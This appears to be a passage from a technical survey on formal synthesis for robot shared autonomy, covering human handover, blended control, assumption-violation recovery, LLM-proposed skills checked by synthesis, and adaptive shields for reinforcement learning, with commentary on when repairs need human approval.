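Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, model the delay before a person is ready to take over. They combine three MDPs, which describe how the robot behaves under automatic control, how it behaves under human control, and how the person's attention changes when the robot asks for it. The person can take control only in certain states of attention.

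In their example, a robot arm has to put a small object and a large one into a box. The probabilities that an attempt succeeds are:

| | Small object | Large object |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control | 85% | 50% |
| Human control | 95% | 75% |

Each request for attention works with probability 0.85. If the robot repeats the request at every step, the probability that the person is still not paying attention after three steps is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The model therefore gives a probability for every possible delay instead of the single number T. Real delays may not follow this pattern, because someone who has missed two requests is perhaps more likely than average to miss the next.

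The program searches for a strategy that balances a high probability of satisfying an LTL formula against low human effort. It discounts both over time, so early success counts for more than late success. Each step counts as 10 units of effort if the person ends up paying attention and 5 if not.

If only success matters, the robot asks for attention immediately and leaves as much as possible to the person. If only effort matters, it never asks, because it will eventually get both objects into the box by itself. With weights of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for effort, it asks for help with the large object. Once only the small one is left, it tells the person they can relax. If they are still attentive, they make one attempt at the small object. If that fails and their attention has dropped, the robot takes over.

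Fu and Topcu point out that their model of human control doesn't depend on the person's state of mind. In the model, a bored or tired operator succeeds as often as a fresh one, provided they are paying attention. Combining the model with Feng and colleagues' treatment of fatigue would address this, but would require measuring many more probabilities.

### Blending two commands

The person and the machine can also steer at the same time. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, consider a wheelchair whose user has to cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner that moves at random. In each state s, the wheelchair chooses action a with probability

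b(s) · human(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · machine(s, a).

Here human(s, a) is the probability that the user would choose action a in state s, machine(s, a) is the probability that the automatic controller would, and b(s) is the weight given to the user. The designer usually chooses a low weight for states where the user tends to make dangerous choices. The program then computes the machine's probabilities so that the blend meets the safety requirement and changes the user's behaviour as little as possible.

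In a small example from the paper, the user makes two decisions, each between a risky and a cautious action. The risky action leads towards an accident with probability 0.6 and the cautious one with probability 0.4. An accident happens only if both decisions turn out badly. A user who chooses at random has an accident 25% of the time, but the specification allows at most 21%. To meet that limit, the blend can choose the risky action at most 29% of the time. If the user's weight is 0.6, no solution exists, because the user's choices alone make the blend choose the risky action 30% of the time.

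The guarantee assumes that the user behaves as the model predicts. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the user always chose the risky action instead.

| Weight of the user | Machine's probability of the risky action | Accidents, user as predicted | Accidents, user always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 21% | 22% |
| 0 | 0.29 | 21% | 21% |

A lower weight limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but it also gives the user less control.

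Jansen and colleagues asked five people to steer a simulated wheelchair and used their moves to estimate a strategy for each person. They report detailed results for one participant, on an 8-by-8 grid. This person's own strategy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, below the required 0.7. The machine's strategy alone had a probability of 0.906, and the blend of the two had 0.747. Respecting the user's choices therefore made the journey considerably less safe than it would have been under fully automatic control. A real wheelchair would need a much stricter requirement than 0.7.

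### Letting the person intervene at any time

Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, don't need to predict what the person will do. Their robot carries out its task by itself, and the person can push it off course with a joystick whenever they like. The robot's velocity is

u = u_robot + κ · u_human,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden region. If the designer sets a safety distance of 1 metre and a buffer of 0.5 metres, for example, κ is 0 within 1 metre of the region, 0.5 at a distance of 1.25 metres, and 1 from 1.5 metres onwards. Close to the region, the joystick has no effect.

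The forbidden regions depend on the task. As in maximum realizability, the specification has a hard part and a soft part. The program finds the states from which the robot can no longer satisfy the hard part. Guo and colleagues prove that the robot never enters these states, whatever the person does with the joystick. The proof assumes that the robot can move in any direction at the commanded velocity, and that its own controller steers away from the boundary.

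In a simulated office, the hard part required the robot to make deliveries and stay out of one room, and the soft part was to avoid a certain corridor. When the operator tried to drive the robot into the forbidden room, κ approached 0 and the robot stayed out. When the operator drove it through the corridor, the robot complied and lowered the weight on the soft rule from 30 to about 16. It then chose shorter routes through the corridor. This is useful if the operator was showing a preference, but the robot would make the same change after a one-time detour around a spill.

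Guo and colleagues state that the robot always satisfies the hard part, but the proof about the joystick covers only safety. If the hard part requires the robot to keep returning to its charger, someone who steadily pushes it away can keep it from arriving without driving it into a forbidden state. The robot can complete the task only if the person eventually lets go.

### Advising the person

The machine can also leave the person in control of their own actions and advise them. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) studies tasks that a robot can't keep safe by itself. In its example, a person and a robot assemble parts on the same table and must never work with the same piece at once. The robot can avoid pieces that the person is holding, but it can't stop the person from reaching for a piece the robot is holding.

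The program models the work as a game in which the two take turns, and computes which of the person's moves to advise against:

1. Start with the unsafe states.
2. Add every state from which all moves lead into the set, and repeat until the set stops growing. From these states, nobody can prevent an accident.
3. Advise against every move by the person that leads into the set.

This advice is enough to keep the work safe, provided the starting state isn't in the set. It has the same form as the assumptions that the handover method derives from a minimum cut. That method alerts the driver after another car has made a forbidden move, whereas here the program warns the person before they make one.

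Adding advice can sometimes leave the person freer. Tumova and Dimarogonas measure how limiting the advice is by the average number of forbidden moves per turn, in the worst case over a long run. In one of their examples, the necessary warnings alone can lead to a part of the game where the person faces two forbidden moves at every turn. One extra warning at the start steers play away from that part, and the person then needs no further warnings.

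The person can ignore an extra warning without causing an accident, and the program then switches to another set of advice. If the person ignores a necessary warning, an accident becomes unavoidable in the model, and Tumova and Dimarogonas say the system has to stop immediately. They didn't implement the method or test it with people. The search for the least limiting advice checks every possible set of extra warnings, so it would take too long for large tasks.

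The strategy templates of Gitelson and colleagues, which let a robot arm change its plan during play, also cover tasks with liveness requirements. A template for the person forbids some moves, allows others only finitely often, and specifies groups of moves from which the person must choose again and again if they keep getting the chance. The robot always warns about forbidden moves. It counts how often the person breaks the other two kinds of rule, and asks for a change only when the frequency exceeds a threshold that the designer sets.

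Gitelson and colleagues tested this in a cooking game with a simulated person. The robot and the person each had a recipe for onion soup and didn't know the other's.

| Recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Both need exactly three onions | Both recipes succeeded without any requests. |
| Robot needs three, person needs two | With a threshold of 7%, each recipe succeeded about half the time. |
| Robot needs at least two, person at most two | With frequent requests, both recipes succeeded in up to 95% of runs. |

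In the second case, a higher threshold meant fewer soups for the robot and more for the person, so the threshold determines whose goal takes priority when the two conflict. The results don't show how often a real cook would tolerate being corrected, or whether the cook would follow the requests.

### What each scheme needs to know about the person

| Scheme | What the designer has to know | What it guarantees | What happens if that is wrong |
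|---|---|---|---|
| Handover with a fixed T | The longest time the person needs | The robot stays out of failure-prone states until the person takes over. | The person may take over too late to prevent a failure. |
| Feng and colleagues, fixed probabilities | Error rates, fatigue and choice of roads | The best expected time or risk | The drone still flies, but the mission may take longer or be more dangerous than calculated. |
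| Feng and colleagues, worst case | How often the operator leaves the choice to the drone, plus error rates and fatigue | A bound on expected time or risk, whichever roads the operator chooses | The bound no longer holds. |
| Fu and Topcu | How attention responds to requests, and how well the person performs | The best balance of success and effort for the chosen weights | The robot may ask for help too often or too rarely. |
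| Jansen and colleagues | How likely each command is in each state | A minimum probability of success | The probability can fall below the minimum. |
| Guo and colleagues | Nothing, for safety | The robot never enters a state that rules out the hard task. | Safety still holds, but a person who never lets go can block progress. |
| Tumova and Dimarogonas | That the person follows the necessary warnings | Safety | One ignored warning makes an accident unavoidable. |
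| Gitelson and colleagues | That the person eventually follows requests | The robot keeps completing its task. | The robot may never complete its task. |

Guo and colleagues can guarantee safety without knowing anything about the person because their robot can stay safe by itself. The handover method and the least-limiting guidelines are for tasks where the robot can't, so the person has to provide part of the safety and any guarantee depends on what they do. A designer can reduce that dependence by giving the robot a safe fallback, such as stopping, if the task allows one.

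## When an assumption breaks while the robot is running

A safe fallback is also useful when the robot's surroundings violate an assumption in the specification. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) give a small example in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*. A robot has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area without ever being in the same region as an obstacle. An aisle and a walkway connect the two areas, but the robot's only driving skill uses the aisle. The specification assumes that the obstacle will stay in the walkway, where it starts, but it moves into the aisle before the robot has left the assembly area.

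The guarantee holds only until an assumption breaks. Synthesis checked the controller only against obstacles that stay put, so if one moves, the proof no longer rules out the robot driving on into the aisle.

### Detecting the violation

A safety assumption restricts one step at a time. To check it, a monitor needs two successive input readings and the skill that the robot was running between them. Meng and Kress-Gazit's program turns each assumption into a true-or-false formula about the readings and the skill, and passes it to a solver. In the example, the assumption is G (obstacle in walkway ⇒ X obstacle in walkway), meaning that an obstacle in the walkway stays there. The obstacle is in the walkway at the first reading and in the aisle at the second, so the formula is false. The monitor reports which assumption failed, and the robot interrupts its skill.

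The monitor needs the current skill as input because some assumptions describe what skills do. It is also a violation if the robot tries to pick up a cup and ends with an empty gripper. The monitor still cannot detect violations of liveness assumptions such as GF ¬person.

### What the robot can do next

- **Stop.** This is the simplest response if standing still is safe. It usually is in a corridor, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.
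- **Continue and protect the safety rules.** Some synthesis methods prepare for this in advance. In 2014, Ehlers and Topcu described controllers that tolerate violations lasting up to k steps, provided that at least b normal steps separate them. That suits a flickering sensor better than an obstacle that has moved for good.
- **Relax the assumption and synthesise again.** The new specification allows what has just happened. If a controller still exists, the robot can carry on with the skills it has.
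- **Add a skill.** If no controller exists after the relaxation, a new ability may make one possible, such as driving through the walkway.
- **Call a person.** The person can take over the controls or supply missing information. An earlier method by Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit asks the user for a liveness assumption, for example that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot then waits for it to do so. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot whose software asks for a correction in ordinary language after a failure. It stores the correction as a rule or a piece of code, which a language model reads before writing the robot's next program, so the person doesn't have to repeat it.

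### The cup that empties on the way

Meng and Kress-Gazit combined several of these responses and tested them on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a mock factory. The robot must take an empty cup to the loading table and a full one to the assembly table. It may not carry an empty cup into the assembly area or a full one into the loading area. Under the specification's assumptions, the cup becomes full only on the loading table and empty only on the assembly table.

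In one test, the robot is halfway to the assembly area with a full cup when the cup becomes empty. (The researchers changed its status from a keyboard.) Recovery takes five steps:

1. The monitor finds the broken assumption, and the robot interrupts its driving skill.
2. The program relaxes the assumption. If the old condition was ψ, the new one is "ψ, or exactly the transition just observed". The present situation becomes the starting state, and the interrupted goal comes first. This took 0.4 seconds.
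3. The program checks whether a controller exists. None does, because no skill starts at the halfway point, and finishing the interrupted skill would take an empty cup into the assembly area.
4. The program searches for new skills. After 10.7 seconds it found two, which together lead back to the loading area through a neighbouring region.
5. The program synthesises a new controller in 1.4 seconds, and the robot returns the cup to the loading table.

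The search in step 4 builds on *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022). The program picks one step of an existing skill at random and changes where it starts or ends, so that it leads from a state where the robot can't complete the task to one where it can. It repeats this until the specification is realizable, then drops any unnecessary new skills. A motion planner looks for a physical path for each remaining skill. If it finds none, the program rules that skill out and searches again.

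The results vary between runs because the choices are random. In another run, the program took 38 seconds but found a single skill that leads straight back. The table shows all three violations from the main run.

| What happened | Relaxing | Finding skills | New controller | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared on the table where the robot was going to put a block. | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s | One, to put the block where the stone had been |
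| The cup became empty on the way. | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s | Two, to drive back |
| A cone appeared in the robot's path. | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s | Three, to drive around the cone |

The relaxation in step 2 fixes the value of every proposition, so it allows the cup to become empty only at that halfway point, during that skill, with the block, the stone and the cone where they were. If the cup empties again after the cone has moved, the monitor detects another violation and the robot has to stop again. Such a narrow relaxation preserves most of the original assumptions, but it could lead to many interruptions.

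New skills can't repair every violation. If the obstacle moves into the aisle while the robot is there, the robot has broken its safety rule. New skills also don't help if the robot fails because its motors or position estimates are unreliable.

### Letting a language model propose the skills

Random search becomes very slow as the number of propositions grows. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, therefore ask a language model for the skills and keep the synthesis program as a checker:

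1. Before the robot starts work, the model describes the propositions and the controller's behaviour in plain English.
2. After a violation, the model receives these descriptions, the task, the existing skills and the broken assumption. It proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A program checks the format, adds the skills to the relaxed specification, and uses Slugs to check whether it is realizable.
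4. If it isn't, the program computes a counterstrategy and condenses it into a sentence or two for the model, which tries again.

The raw counterstrategy would be hard for the model to use, so the model gets feedback based on it instead. If the counterstrategy contains a dead end, the feedback includes the skill that led there and the safety rule it broke. If it contains a trap, the feedback includes the goals that the robot can't reach. For the emptied cup, one proposed route went through the region where the cone was standing, and the feedback included the rule against two objects in one region. Another proposal would never have got the cup back to the loading table. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't result in an unproved controller.

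Meng and colleagues tested this on 12 violations, three in each of four workspaces: the factory, an enlarged version of it, an apartment where a robot does the laundry, and an emergency department patrolled by a swarm of robots. The language model was the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-preview. They ran each violation three times, with at most five rounds of feedback and 3,000 seconds per run.

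| Version | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| INPROVF | 35 of 36 | 97.22% |
| Without the translation into plain English | 20 of 36 | 55.56% |
| Without feedback from the counterstrategy | 26 of 36 | 72.22% |

On the small factory, the earlier random search took 144 seconds on average and INPROVF took 92. On the nine violations in the larger workspaces, the earlier search never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When it was run on one of them without the limit, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

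The comparison of times somewhat favours INPROVF, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The random search was unoptimised and ran on an ordinary processor, while the language model ran on specialised hardware. The times also exclude preparing the descriptions in step 1, which took 38 to 82 seconds per workspace, though the robot's operators need to do this only once.

Current models are far stronger than o1-preview, so they would probably need fewer rounds, and the plain-English descriptions may matter less to them. The check still seems worth having. In tests reported in *VASO* (2026), language models used feedback from execution to improve skills for Jackal, a wheeled robot, and PX4, flight software for drones. Even with the best resulting skill, more than one plan in twenty violated its formal specification. VASO therefore translates each plan into a graph of states and runs a model checker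 on it. This shows whether a given plan is correct, whereas INPROVF's check shows that the robot has a winning strategy against every environment the assumptions allow.

### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and nothing guarantees that those actions are safe. Synthesis can produce a shield, rather than a whole controller, to filter the agent's actions. The shield lets an action through if it obeys the safety guarantees and keeps play in a winning state, and otherwise substitutes one that does. The goals therefore stay achievable, but the shield doesn't force the agent to pursue them.

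A shield depends on its assumptions as much as any other synthesised controller does. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair the specification when an assumption fails. In the first test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must be on at the step after high water and off at the step after methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict and the shield has no action left to allow.

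The program then pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to allow what has happened. If the specification is still realizable, the repair is complete. Otherwise, a second program, which learns logical rules from examples, uses a counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees. For the mine, the repair drops the assumption and requires pumping only when water is high and there is no methane.

The table shows results from a simulated mine where high water and methane can occur together. Rewards are negative because they represent penalties, so values closer to zero are better. The learning agents' figures are averages over ten training runs.

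| Controller | Reward | Episodes that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Synthesised from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield that enforces both rules where it can | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Learning agent trained with penalties for unsafe actions (PPO-Lagrangian) | −691 | 1% |

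The last column measures success against the weakened rules, so a mine that floods while methane is present counts as a success. To require that high water eventually clears, Georgescu and colleagues had to add an assumption that there are infinitely many times when methane is absent for two steps in a row. The monitor can't detect a violation of this assumption, but it can issue a warning when methane hasn't been absent for two steps in a row for a long time.

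The second test uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubled once 48 of the 64 units were left. The repaired specification kept the rule about oxygen but dropped two of the rescue goals. The agent never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive shield and scored 59 on average, whereas it always ran out with the original shield and scored 0. Two agents trained with safety constraints instead of a shield also avoided running out of oxygen, but scored only about 20.

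When oxygen consumption doubled, the submarine had 48 units left, enough to surface from any depth. Its maximum depth is 92 and it rises 4 units per step, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. If consumption had doubled at 40 units, a submarine at the bottom would have run out whatever the repaired specification required. The agent can continue safely after a repair only if the violation is noticed while a safe course of action still exists, but Georgescu and colleagues state safe continuation as a general result.

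### Weakening a rule instead of deleting it

A repair program that stops at the first realizable specification may give up more than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, show this with an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually answer every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When this turned out to be false, an earlier program deleted both the assumption and the ban on grants while the bus is locked.

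The 2026 method replaces the assumption "never locked" with "unlocked infinitely often" and keeps every guarantee. This is the better repair, but the new assumption is a liveness property, so a bus that stays locked forever will never trigger an alarm.

The program can weaken a rule of the form G (a ⇒ b) by adding a condition to a, adding an alternative to b, or replacing b with F b. It weakens the broken assumptions first and changes guarantees only if that doesn't restore realizability. It ranks the results by the strength of their guarantees, with the strongest first, and breaks ties in favor of stronger assumptions.

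The preference for strong assumptions is unusual, since designers who add an assumption normally want the weakest one that works. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single observation gives little reason to weaken an assumption in one direction instead of another. After a wrong guess, the robot may lose a guarantee at the next violation. This is a reason for caution, but a program that kept the original specification could also start again from it, using both observations. In the meantime, a controller built for the weaker assumption would meet the same guarantees in more environments.

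If two repairs keep different guarantees, logic gives no way to rank them. In the mine, deleting either pump rule makes the specification realizable, but one deletion produces a controller that always pumps and the other produces one that never pumps. Judging which is worse requires knowing that methane explodes, so Georgescu and colleagues would leave the choice to someone who knows the domain.

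In tests on five small specifications, the method found a repair for each that ranks above anything deletion can produce. The reported repair for the mine pump keeps all the original guarantees, which is suspect because two of them conflict. After a step where high water and methane occur together, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so no controller can obey both. The repaired specification can be realizable only because of its assumptions, for example if they imply that nothing can follow that step. The method allows such assumptions because it counts any condition on the next step as satisfied at the end of a recording.

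The search is also large. The mine pump has only two inputs and one output, but the program went through 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable specifications before it selected a single repair. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow to run during operation and suggest preparing repairs for likely failures in advance.

### What a verified repair proves

The final check in these methods establishes only that the updated specification is realizable, and a specification with no guarantees would also pass. As with repairs at design time, the new assumptions may also be false. The observation proves that the old ones were wrong, but it is little help in predicting what the robot's surroundings will do next.

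The synthesis program treats a new skill as just a list of states that the robot passes through. The motion planner adds evidence that a path exists. Even so, the gripper may drop the cup or the wheels may slip on the floor. If the skill fails in practice, the robot is again running under a broken assumption.

Producing the proof also takes time, and the robot has no guarantee between the violation and the start of the new controller. The Stretch needed between 12.5 and 98 seconds for each recovery and could wait that long, but a car at 50 km/h would cover about 170 metres in even the shortest of those times. If something else moves during the computation, the new controller may also start from a situation that no longer exists.

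### When a person should approve the change

Whether a repair needs approval depends on what it changes. If the repair only widens the assumptions to allow the observed event, and the robot can still meet all its old guarantees with its old skills, the robot can reasonably continue on its own and record the change for later review. The exception is a repair that replaces a safety assumption with a liveness assumption. In that case, someone who knows the building should confirm that the bus will eventually be unlocked or the corridor will eventually clear, because the monitor can't detect that this will never happen.

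A person should approve a new skill before the robot first uses it near people or fragile objects. In an empty area, the robot could try the skill slowly without asking, if a failed attempt would do no harm.

A person should approve every weakened or deleted guarantee before the robot acts on the change. The adaptive shield makes these changes without approval. Its readable record of them helps an engineer afterwards, but a person has to choose beforehand between risking a flood and risking an explosion. When there is no time to ask, the robot should use only repairs that people have already approved for that kind of failure. If it has none, it should go to its safe fallback and wait for help.
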